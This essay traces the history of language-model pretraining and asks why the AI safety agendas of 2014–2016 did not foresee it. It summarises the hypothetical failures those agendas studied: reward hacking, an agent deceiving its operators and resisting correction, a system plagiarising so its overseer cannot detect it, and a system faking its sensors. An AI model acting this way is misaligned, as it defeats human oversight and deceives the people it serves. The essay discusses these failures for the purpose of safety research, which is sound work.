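# Why the AI safety agendas of 2014–2016 did not foresee self-supervised pretraining

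## Self-supervised pretraining and the rise of language models

Self-supervised pretraining means training a model on a large body of unlabelled data to predict parts of that data from other parts, before any training for particular tasks. When the data is text and the model predicts what comes next, the result is a language model, and nearly all the chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s begin this way. Three documents set out much of the technical agenda of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious unintended harm, shortly before the method took off. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2014 and July 2016, and one from a group of machine-learning researchers in June 2016. All three described advanced AI mainly as a system that pursues an objective or learns from reward, and none devoted much space to large models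 trained to predict internet text. Whether the researchers could have foreseen the method's importance depends partly on how far it had developed by then.

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In the mid-2010s it worked mostly on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning agent should behave. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, came from mainstream machine learning researchers. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at UC Berkeley.

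### What the kinds of machine learning learn from

Supervised learning trains a model on inputs paired with answers, which people usually supply. For example, photographs might be paired with the names of the objects in them, or English sentences with their French translations. Unsupervised learning uses data with no answers attached, and the model has to find structure in it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more, without needing a set of correct answers. A Go program does this when it plays against itself and learns from wins and losses.

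Self-supervised learning is a branch of unsupervised learning that uses the methods of supervised learning. It hides part of the data and trains a model to predict the hidden part. For example, a model can be trained to predict the last word of a sentence, and nobody has to label the data because the sentence already contains the answer. The name is newer than the practice. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI chief and a long-standing advocate of the approach, began to favour "self-supervised" only in 2018, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). In 2014–2016 most researchers wrote "unsupervised learning", which is the term to look for in documents of that time.

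### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the model over real text and penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. For a text of *n* tokens the penalty, or loss, is the average negative log-probability of each token given those before it:

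$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the loss is their average, 2 bits per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over four options at every step would have the same loss. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which is impossible for real text because writers are not fully predictable. Many papers use natural logarithms instead of bits, which would make the loss in this example about 1.39. The loss in bits is also the average length per token to which the model could in principle compress the text. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

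The formula contains no term for grammar, knowledge or reasoning, but text is hard to predict well without them. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned subject–verb agreement gives "are" a higher probability than "is", so it receives a smaller penalty when the next word is "are". Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI used this in 2018 to test GPT-1, the company's first GPT model. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, they had the model judge whether sentences were acceptable English, without training it on that task, by averaging the log-probabilities it gave to a sentence's tokens and setting a cut-off. Performance on this and several other tasks improved steadily as pretraining went on.

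Knowing facts also helps a model predict text. A sentence about who wrote *On the Origin of Species* is easier to complete if the model has stored the answer. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported that GPT-2, the next model in the series, answered that question with "Charles Darwin" at a probability of 83.4%. They tested reasoning with Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense can resolve. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", grammar allows "it" to be either object, and choosing the trophy requires some grasp of size and containment. GPT-2 resolved 70.7% of 273 such sentences, compared with about half for guessing.

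Radford and colleagues offered this argument in the GPT-2 paper as a speculation to test. It is nearly true by definition for an ideal predictor. A translation exercise is a string of text (an instruction, an English sentence, a French sentence), so a model that predicts all text as well as possible also predicts the French part as well as possible. But training may not get near that ideal, because shortcuts can lower the loss as readily as understanding does. GPT-2 often answered "who" questions about a document by picking a name that appeared in it. It answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the smallest of the paper's four models did no better than the 1.0% scored by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Training on prediction pushes a model towards learning grammar, facts and some reasoning, but how much it learns depends heavily on its size.

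### From the transformer to GPT-3

Researchers had trained networks to predict text for years before 2017, mostly with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step depends on the previous one, so training on long passages is slow. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that replaces recurrence with attention. For each position in a text, the transformer scores the other positions for relevance and combines their contents, weighted by those scores. It can do this for all positions at once. In the part of the network that produces text, a mask hides later tokens from earlier positions, so a single training pass over a passage yields a prediction for every token and a measure of its error.

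"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer as a model for translation. The model trained on pairs of sentences, about 4.5 million of them for English and German, without pretraining on raw text. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, it beat the best earlier English–German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. This showed that a network without recurrence could outperform recurrent ones with far less computation for training. The paper appeared in June 2017, eleven months after the last of the three safety agendas.

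For GPT-1, Radford and colleagues pretrained a transformer to predict text from more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) for one task at a time, adding little beyond a single output layer. It set new best results on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating networks designed specifically for the task. Removing pretraining lowered the average score from 74.7 to 59.9, while keeping pretraining but replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered it by only 5.6 points. At least on these tasks, pretraining mattered more than the new architecture, and one pretrained network could serve many purposes.

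GPT-1 still had to be trained on labelled examples for each task, often thousands of them. GPT-2 was tested without that training. It had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as GPT-1, and its training text came from some 8 million web pages linked in well-received Reddit posts. The researchers turned each task into a text to continue. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. For a translation into French, they gave a few sentence pairs and then an English sentence without its translation. GPT-2 scored 55 on a reading comprehension test on which humans scored 89, and it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It did poorly on other tasks, including summarization, where it barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the paper that introduced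 GPT-2, described its performance without task training as far from usable in practice. Still, GPT-2 provided evidence that a model could start to do tasks nobody had trained it on, and that this ability increased with the model's size.

How much more was the subject of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, called power laws, as the number of parameters, the amount of text or the amount of computation grew. For a model with *N* parameters and ample data,

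$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N<sub>c</sub>* is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. That is a slow return: on this formula, halving the loss through size alone would take about nine thousand times as many parameters. But it is a predictable one. GPT-2 had shown that bigger was better across four models, whereas a developer with a scaling law could estimate the gain from a much larger model before paying for it. The shape of the network, its depth against its width for instance, made only a few percent of difference over a wide range. Dario Amodei, the first-named author of *Concrete Problems*, guided the project, and he is also an author of the papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

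These laws summarise experiments, and no theory guarantees that they will continue to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local empirical models because their slopes differ between experimental regimes. A lower loss is also not the same as a useful skill, and the curves alone do not show which skills will appear at which loss.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested both points in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by training GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, on 300 billion tokens. The power law held, with at most a slight departure, over two further orders of magnitude of computation. More surprisingly, GPT-3 could often complete a new case of a task after being shown worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in its prompt (the text a user gives it to continue), with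 no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, and the last score beat those of models trained on the quiz itself. It could also do three-digit arithmetic. GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat fine-tuned models, which GPT-2 had fallen far short of when it attempted tasks from a prompt alone.

GPT-3 struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. They also disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, though they judged the effect small for most datasets. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 nevertheless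 found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from enlarging the model and training it on more text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computation to train larger models. With ten times the computation, the model would be about 5.4 times larger and the training text not quite twice as long. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised this advice, reporting over 400 training runs that suggest increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Its 70-billion-parameter test model, Chinchilla, outperformed GPT-3 and also the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same computation as Chinchilla. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had received fewer than two. Developers now often go well beyond 20 on purpose to get a smaller model that takes less computation to run, as the survey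 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The revision did not change the main finding that more computation lowers the loss.

### Instruction-following and the training pipeline

A base model, which is a language model after pretraining and before any further training, continues text. It does not reliably do what a user asks. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to fix this, and the model they made from GPT-3, InstructGPT, wrote the story. They worked in three steps:

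1. Hired labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

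Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3, a base model, could perform a task when its prompt was full of examples, while a modest amount of human feedback was enough to make InstructGPT act on a plain request. The labellers judged how well an answer served the person asking, so their preference does not mean that the smaller model knew more. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public benchmarks, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

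Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day). For models of the same size, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure.

Developers still build general-purpose models by pretraining them on a vast body of text, then fine-tuning them on demonstrations, then training them with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Self-supervised pretraining was the main driver of AI capability from roughly 2018 to 2024. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, and researchers dispute how much of the newest systems' ability still comes from pretraining.

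## What three early safety agendas said advanced AI would look like

None of the three agendas describes a system that learns from raw text before anyone gives it a task, though all three contain parts of the idea, usually in a minor role.

The documents had different aims. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out six topics, several in logic and decision theory, that they thought researchers should understand before anyone built a machine smarter than humans. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, called this programme "highly theoretical". Amodei and colleagues chose five problems that researchers could study by experiment on the machine learning of 2016. A month later, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed eight problems for MIRI in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, some of which overlapped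 with the earlier lists. In *New paper*, the blog post announcing this second agenda, MIRI explained that the agenda would help most if advanced AI came fairly soon and descended fairly directly from existing machine learning. The 2014 agenda was "more agnostic about when and how" such AI would arrive.

### A system with a goal

Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent agent to seek, by default, resources that people are already using, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. It would then have reasons to deceive its operators and to resist changes to its design. From this they drew three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. All three concern an agent, even the second, because only a system that pursues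 goals needs a specification of them.

"Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" covers problems meant to face "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether it arrives in ten years or a hundred, because nobody yet had a working design to study. The agenda assumes little about the system's algorithms but much more about what the system does, so only some of its problems apply that broadly. Decision theory, one of its six topics, is the study of which available action is best for an agent with given preferences. That question hardly arises for a pretrained language model until somebody uses its predictions to choose actions. Logical uncertainty, the problem of putting probabilities on claims that a reasoner could settle by calculation but has not had time to calculate, carries over better. A language model faces it whenever it has to predict what follows "347 × 892 =".

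Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking, earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend). It has to learn from infrequent human checks to throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones (scalable oversight). While it experiments with ways of mopping, it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). The strategies it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and in use).

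"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. This definition suits a robot designed to clean floors, but it fits GPT-3 awkwardly because few people want text prediction for its own sake, and users supply the tasks after it has been trained.

Taylor and colleagues defined terms that come closer to covering predictive models. They say a system "has beliefs" about a rich domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and "has goals" if it is optimizing some objective function. They call a system an agent if it pursues goals by executing or outputting a series of actions. GPT-2 would have beliefs in this sense, but it is unclear whether it would have goals, because the definition of goals does not distinguish a training process that optimizes a model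 from a model that itself looks for ways to achieve something. This difference is easy to overlook in a game-playing program, where training and play both aim at a high score. It matters a good deal for a language model, because the arguments about resources and deception concern systems that look for ways to achieve something.

In its second agenda, MIRI described five of the eight topics as ways to make systems more reliable when they are "autonomously pursuing real-world goals". The other three are about keeping people involved in a system's decisions.

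### How developers would train it

Soares and Fallenstein wrote very little about training, and their main text does not mention neural networks. They say that correcting a modern AI system simply involves shutting it down and modifying its source code. This describes a hand-written program better than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many parameters that nobody wrote.

They discuss learning from data mainly in connection with human values, and reason by analogy with image recognition. Nobody can write down a rule that identifies cats, but a system can learn one from examples, so an agent might learn values from outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. But they note that if the labels mark happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may favour human-shaped machines that mimic happiness. They also suggest inferring preferences from a model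 of the system's operators. They do not consider that a system might learn much of what people value by reading what people write. They would probably have said that this solves the easier half of the problem, since they argue in the same section that a system can understand what its makers intended and have no motivation to do it.

In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein allowed that "poorly understood heuristics" might be enough to reach superintelligence, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the resulting system with human interests.

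The two agendas of 2016 are more specific about method. Amodei and colleagues named three trends that made safety work more urgent. They listed reinforcement learning (RL) first, because RL agents interact closely with their environment and some of the paper's five problems make sense only for them. The other two trends were more complex agents and environments, and growing autonomy. The rest of the paper discusses "either RL agents or supervised learning systems". They wrote that these are "not the only possible paradigms" but are enough to illustrate the issues, and that similar issues would probably arise in other kinds of system.

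That caveat implicitly covers self-supervised pretraining. The category of supervised learning also covers it if read formally, since pretraining uses supervised methods. But most of the examples are robots, game players, classifiers and speech recognisers, and the researchers describe their subject in the conclusion as machine learning systems "and particularly reinforcement learning agents".

MIRI stated its assumptions about method explicitly. In May 2016 it announced its machine-learning project and assigned half of its team to the work (MIRI, 2016). *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a talk that August, listed the project's assumptions. One was that future AI systems might be substantially similar to present machine learning systems. Another was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like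 ability, might arrive within 20 years, and that it was useful to plan for that case. The project also assumed that it was useful to study "task-directed" AI, which carries out a fairly concrete job such as building a million houses or curing cancer. A written version with the same title (MIRI, 2017) presents the first assumption as plausible, not certain.

To picture future systems, the slides recommend looking at current ones and imagining more powerful versions. This is a reasonable method, but the result depends on which current systems one looks at. Taylor and colleagues cite four pieces of recent progress:

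- a system that described images in captions
- deep reinforcement learning that played a wide variety of Atari games
- the Go program that beat a human champion, which combined supervised learning, reinforcement learning and search
- a statistical model that learned a visual concept from a single example

More powerful versions of these systems would be better players and better recognisers. Only the captioner produced language. It used an attention mechanism related to the one the transformer would rely on a year later, but captioning systems of this kind learned from pictures paired with descriptions, not from text alone. The list shows which successes came to mind when MIRI's researchers wanted to convey how fast machine learning was moving, but four examples in an introduction are too few to show that MIRI was unaware of work on language modelling.

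### Where language came in

Language appears in all three agendas, but never as the source of a system's general ability. Soares and Fallenstein gave computer vision and natural language processing as examples of work that people could leave to an advanced AI. They wrote that an automated engineer could contribute to both "even if its own visual or linguistic abilities were initially lacking". They added that most agents with a goal would have an incentive to improve these abilities, to model the world better and interact with it.

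Language models learned their abilities in the opposite order. They first became fluent by predicting text, and their programming skill came from that training and later stages built on it. The 2014 passage is about which work people can safely delegate, and the words "even if" make the case hypothetical, so it was not a failed forecast. Still, it treats language as a separate skill that a capable engineer could add later, which the GPT models gave strong reason to doubt.

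Amodei and colleagues mention a language model once, while explaining distributional shift. A system given unfamiliar inputs may be both wrong and confident. For instance, a classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it, or a language model could output offensive text that it confidently rates as unproblematic. They then turn to autonomous agents, where they see "even greater potential for something bad to happen".

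This ranking matches what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said about autonomy. The paper argued that systems that only output a recommendation to people, "such as speech systems", typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm, while a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct or oversee. The claim was hedged, and it is hard to dispute for a speech recogniser and a factory controller. But it would class GPT-3 as low-risk because it only outputs text, even though it can write false or abusive text on almost any subject. The boundary is also less firm than the claim suggests, because a model that outputs text becomes part of a system that acts as soon as somebody runs the text as commands.

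MIRI's 2016 agenda contains the imagined system that most resembles a later language model. Taylor and colleagues describe a machine learning system that writes original novels after training on a corpus of human ones. They use it to explain informed oversight, the problem of training a system so that its overseer can judge its work accurately. The system might copy a novel and reword it so that a text search finds nothing. It could do this undetected even if it were much less intelligent than its overseer, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

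In the slides for the August talk, Taylor and colleagues turned the story writer into a reinforcement learner. A human scores each story, and the system's objective is to write one that it predicts will score highly. Neither version discusses what else a system might learn from a large corpus of fiction, such as facts about people and places or how to carry on an argument. In a related topic, robust human imitation, the system would learn from a large corpus of questions that one person has answered, although MIRI doubted that anyone could implement strict imitation efficiently.

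### Unlabelled data and generative models

*Concrete Problems* mentions methods that learn without labels more often than it mentions language. Several of these methods use generative models, which represent how the data is distributed and can usually produce new examples. A language model is one kind of generative model. The table lists where the paper mentions unsupervised learning, generative models or language models, along with one use of "pretraining" in a different sense.

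| Topic | What appears there | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A "reward autoencoder" (an autoencoder compresses data and then reconstructs it) | An idea for making an agent act so that an observer can work out its goal |
| Reward hacking | Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them | An analogy for a reward function that searches for the agent's tricks |
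| Reward hacking | "Reward pretraining" | Supervised learning of a reward function before the agent starts to act |
| Scalable oversight | Semi-supervised RL, including unsupervised value iteration and unsupervised model learning | Faster learning when the agent sees its reward only occasionally |
| Distributional shift | A language model that outputs offensive text | An example of confident error |
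| Distributional shift | "Self-taught learning", a 2007 method for transferring knowledge from unlabelled data | One of several citations for transfer learning |
| Distributional shift | Generative models of the data | A way to handle changed inputs, with a warning that such models are fragile |
| Distributional shift | Unsupervised learning by the method of moments | Learning under weaker assumptions than maximum likelihood needs |
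| Distributional shift | Unsupervised risk estimation | Estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data |
| Related work | A generative network that synthesizes the inputs to which neurons respond most | One of several citations on transparency |

Unlabelled data plays its largest role in semi-supervised RL. Amodei and colleagues suggest an experiment in which an agent sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes and has to learn nearly as fast as if it saw the reward in every episode. They also imagine an agent that learns Atari games from a handful of questions about points and does the rest of its learning "in an almost totally unsupervised fashion". The unlabelled data here is the agent's own episodes of play, and it is used to reduce the need for human feedback.

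Amodei and colleagues' remark about fragile generative models bears more directly on pretraining. They cite five works, dated from 1994 to 2015, as evidence that generative approaches to semi-supervised learning can do very badly when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. These methods choose parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible, as language-model pretraining does. A reader could reasonably have come to distrust such objectives. But they also noted that very expressive models, such as very large neural networks, might reduce the problem, though some of it would remain because finite data limits how complex a model anyone can learn. GPT-2 and GPT-3 later used very large networks, but in 2016 the suggestion was a passing remark in a technical discussion of distributional shift.

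Taylor and colleagues gave prediction a larger part, in a section on how to define goals about the world instead of goals about a system's sensors. Suppose a system should put a sandwich in a room. In state A there is a real sandwich. In state B there is a printed picture of one in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and the system has tricked a person into pressing the approval button. The sensors give the same readings in both. The proposal is to learn a compressed description φ of states of the world, and to score a state *S* by how close it comes to a known state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich:

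$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert$$

The score is useful only if φ gives A and B different descriptions. The two states look alike now but lead to different observations later, for instance when the camera moves and the picture turns out to be flat. So if the system chooses φ to make future observations easy to predict, φ will plausibly describe the two states differently.

Much the same reasoning explains why predicting text can teach a model grammar and facts. Taylor and colleagues applied the idea to an agent's own observations, and they wanted to use it to specify what the agent should pursue, not to make the agent capable. They also found that it fails when a system plugs itself into a simulated world, where it could receive exactly the observations that a real sandwich would produce. As a partial remedy, they suggested requiring φ to change slowly over time, and they said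 that the approach needed more work.

The same agenda discusses two kinds of generative model for imitating people, generative adversarial networks (introduced in 2014) and variational autoencoders (2013), but not training a network to predict the next word of what people write. The 2014 agenda starts with sequence prediction, in the ideal form of Solomonoff induction, but Soares and Fallenstein soon move on to AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts to gain reward, because intelligence "is not simply an induction problem".

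### The research landscape of January 2017

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) gives some evidence of what other safety researchers pictured. Richard Mallah wrote it as input for brainstorming at the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, and it maps well over a hundred topics. It lists "Unsupervised Model Learning" under realistic world-models, "Other Generative Models" alongside generative adversarial networks under human imitation, and "Predicting Future Observations" as a way to avoid reward hacking. It also has a group of topics on giving machines common sense, including "Seeded Common Sense". No topic names language models or learning from text, and the only one with "pretraining" in its name is the reward pretraining of *Concrete Problems*.

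This is weak evidence about independent opinion, because Mallah notes that the document borrows heavily from all three agendas, and the people who gave him feedback included Taylor, Soares and Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*. However, he also added a good deal of his own. The document covers infinite ethics, moral trade and the safety of whole brain emulation, so it would probably have included language models too if anyone he consulted had pressed for them.

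### What the agendas left out

By July 2016, the agendas had between them mentioned unlabelled data, generative models and language models. They also anticipated some of what now comes after pretraining. Amodei and colleagues proposed training a model to predict reward from a limited number of human evaluations, then using its estimates wherever the real reward was missing. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this six years later with the reward model for InstructGPT.

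None of the three agendas describes the first stage of the pipeline, in which a large model learns to predict a broad body of text before it has any task. None includes the idea that general knowledge, reasoning or engineering skill could come from such training. As a result, they do not describe a system whose users set its task from one prompt to the next, and they contain almost nothing about harm from text itself.

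The omission counts most against MIRI's second agenda, because Taylor and colleagues set out to reason forward from the machine learning of their day, when researchers had already been training neural networks to predict text for years. It counts less against the other two. Soares and Fallenstein made few claims about how developers would train advanced AI, and their argument depends little on the training method. Amodei and colleagues said they had picked two paradigms for illustration.

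## Four explanations of the omission

People who have looked back on this period, several of them from MIRI, give four explanations for why text prediction had so small a part in the agendas. Two differ on how good the evidence was in 2016, another is that the way safety researchers thought about AI was to blame, and the last is that the agendas left out nothing they needed.

### Limited evidence

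On the limited-evidence explanation, the omission was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time:

1. By mid-2016, the most impressive results in AI came from labelled data and from RL.
2. Networks that predicted text wrote amusing but barely coherent passages, and nobody had shown that a network could pick up general skills this way.
3. Most experts outside AI safety did not expect text prediction to lead to general ability either.
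4. Researchers who cannot study everything should concentrate on the methods that the evidence favours.

It follows that the authors were right to give text prediction little space, even though it later turned out to matter a great deal.

An admission by Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, fits this explanation. He wrote that he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", for example before it could match humans at science in general. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. The admission is about timing and order, since neither had thought that machines would never master language. It does not show whether they had too little evidence to predict this or had enough and did not use it.

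In 2022 Nate Soares, the first author of the 2014 agenda, recalled that at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 he gave deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) a 10–40% chance of leading all the way to AGI. He added that he and Yudkowsky revised their views considerably in 2015 and 2016, in the wake of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a human champion. Soares was recalling this seven years later, and he hedged it. But if he remembers correctly, the result that most impressed MIRI's leaders was a success for RL and search. MIRI published its machine-learning agenda four months after AlphaGo's victory.

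Some people outside MIRI also expected RL to become the dominant approach. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from the same period, Gwern Branwen argued that agents that learn by RL would be more intelligent and more valuable than "tool AIs", which only classify or predict and leave every action to people. He reasoned that all problems are ultimately RL problems. A safety researcher who believed this had little reason to spend years on a system that only predicts. But Branwen is an independent writer, and his essay doesn't show what machine-learning researchers in general believed.

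### Ignored evidence

A critic can accept everything Bensinger and Soares admit and still think that the researchers should have done better. The argument goes like this:

1. By 2016, leading machine-learning researchers, Yann LeCun among them, were saying in public that learning to predict was the main thing AI still lacked.
2. MIRI's own theory put prediction at the base of intelligence. The 2014 agenda starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every program consistent with the data by its simplicity.
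3. Anyone who took both points seriously could have asked what a very good predictor of human text would be able to do. Asking required no large experiment.
4. The stakes were high enough to justify spending some effort on the question.

On this view, at least one of the agendas should have included a substantial section on predictive models, and leaving it out was a mistake by the standards of 2016.

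The writer janus, later one of the best-known critics of the older safety categories, has admitted to a mistake of this kind. In the mid-2010s janus trained small networks to predict text one character at a time and enjoyed their strange output, but never considered what would happen if they kept getting better at it. janus calls this a "huge mistake" and dates the change of mind to GPT-3. The missing argument is that people write down their reasoning and plans, so a model that kept improving at predicting what they write would eventually have to predict the reasoning and plans too.

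This testimony is only limited evidence against the agendas. janus already had working text predictors and still did not see the point until GPT-3, which suggests that it was much less obvious in 2016 than it is now. A researcher choosing what to work on also needed to know how close a real network could come to ideal prediction with the computers of the next few years, and the argument includes no estimate of that.

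Soares also concedes to the critics that MIRI's staff "were slow to update about how far deep learning might go", and that they did worse than people who were openly optimistic about it before late 2015 or early 2016. He singles out Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for making specific early predictions that came true. If some people forecast deep learning better, there was probably evidence to forecast it from. But a researcher in 2016 could have fully believed in deep learning and still bet on RL, so the concession does not settle whether anyone had good reason to bet on text.

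### The agent frame

The agent-frame explanation puts the fault in the questions that safety researchers asked. Scott Alexander's *Janus Simulators* describes how early writers, "without knowing how future AIs would work", sorted advanced AI into three kinds. An agent has a built-in goal and pursues it without further instructions. A genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers a question and waits for another. These writers spent much of the 2010s debating which design would be safest. janus's complaint is that GPT fits none of the three, and that forcing it into one leads to confusion (janus's alternative is to call it a simulator). The explanation can be set out as follows:

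1. Safety researchers approached an advanced AI by asking what it would want and what it would do to get it.
2. This question has a clear answer for an agent. It has a fairly clear one for a genie or an oracle, which at least has an order to carry out or a question to answer.
3. It has no clear answer for a model that assigns probabilities to text, because such a model can continue the words of a character with almost any goal.
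4. People tend to overlook things for which they have no category.

If this is right, the authors would probably have passed over predictive models even with much better evidence of what prediction could do.

Part of janus's complaint is about vocabulary. The word "agent" makes it easy to imagine a more powerful agent and work out what it would do. There was no corresponding word for a system trained on a prediction task so hard that only a general intelligence could do it well. janus suspects that the missing word both resulted from neglect and contributed to it, because it is hard to discuss something without a name. janus also gives three reasons why the focus on agents was not foolish. Agents are dangerous for theoretical reasons, RL looked like the way to AGI, and agents are useful enough that people would build them. By 2022, janus thought that recent progress had weakened the last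 two reasons, but still found the first compelling.

Alex Flint's *Beware over use of the agent model* gives a more general version of the worry. The agent model divides the world into an environment and an agent that observes it and acts on it. Flint thinks people forget they are using a model because it is such a good one. Someone who looks at intelligent systems only through one model cannot easily tell which features belong to the systems and which come from the model. Flint was writing about AI design in general, so he supports step 4 of the argument but does not show that it applies to the agendas of 2014–2016. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) makes a similar complaint about AI research as a whole, and finds the idea of an autonomous, goal-pursuing entity nearly everywhere in it. If so, safety researchers shared the habit with the rest of their field.

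A later comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, tries to say what the frame contained. It attributes three assumptions to the agent-foundations research done before large language models:

- A system's way of making decisions is separate from its picture of the world, so that one could in principle connect it to a different picture.
- The decision-making part is much shorter to describe than the picture of the world, and people can understand it.
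- As systems become more powerful, their decisions come closer to an ideal theory that researchers could write down.

The commenter thinks all three assumptions are false of language models, in which a single network mixes knowledge and decision-making. The commenter inferred the list from what the researchers worked on, and says only that they "appear" to have assumed these things. But Soares's recollections give some evidence that they made the second assumption. He describes Yudkowsky's best guess as an AI that would look small, clean and well understood next to the products of deep learning.

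The first assumption does the most to explain the omission. If prediction and decision-making are separate parts, a researcher can treat the predictor as a component someone else will supply and study only decision-making. This would explain how MIRI could base its theory on prediction yet write so little about predictive models.

### A different purpose

MIRI's staff have mostly defended the agendas in another way, by denying that they were forecasts of how developers would train AI. In its strongest form, the different-purpose explanation runs:

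1. The authors looked for problems that would arise for any sufficiently capable system, however developers trained it.
2. Such a list makes no prediction about training methods, so a new method does not refute it.
3. An AI that can do very hard things, such as original science, will act in pursuit of goals even if its training began with predicting text.
4. A text predictor is therefore either too weak to raise the problems on the list or a stage on the way to a system that does raise them.

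There was then nothing for the authors to foresee, and the fair test of the agendas is whether their problems turn up.

Bensinger holds this view alongside his admission about timing. He calls it a "weirdly common misunderstanding" that MIRI's case for AI risk depended on AI being bad at language, and says MIRI had been stating the opposite for more than 15 years. An AI that talks well would still need the right goals. Others on MIRI's side say they would certainly have answered yes if asked in those years whether a superintelligence would be very good at predicting human text. This is easy to believe, because the 2014 agenda distinguished understanding from motivation. But they would have been describing a finished superintelligence, which can predict text because it can do almost everything, whereas pretraining starts with predicting text and develops other abilities from it.

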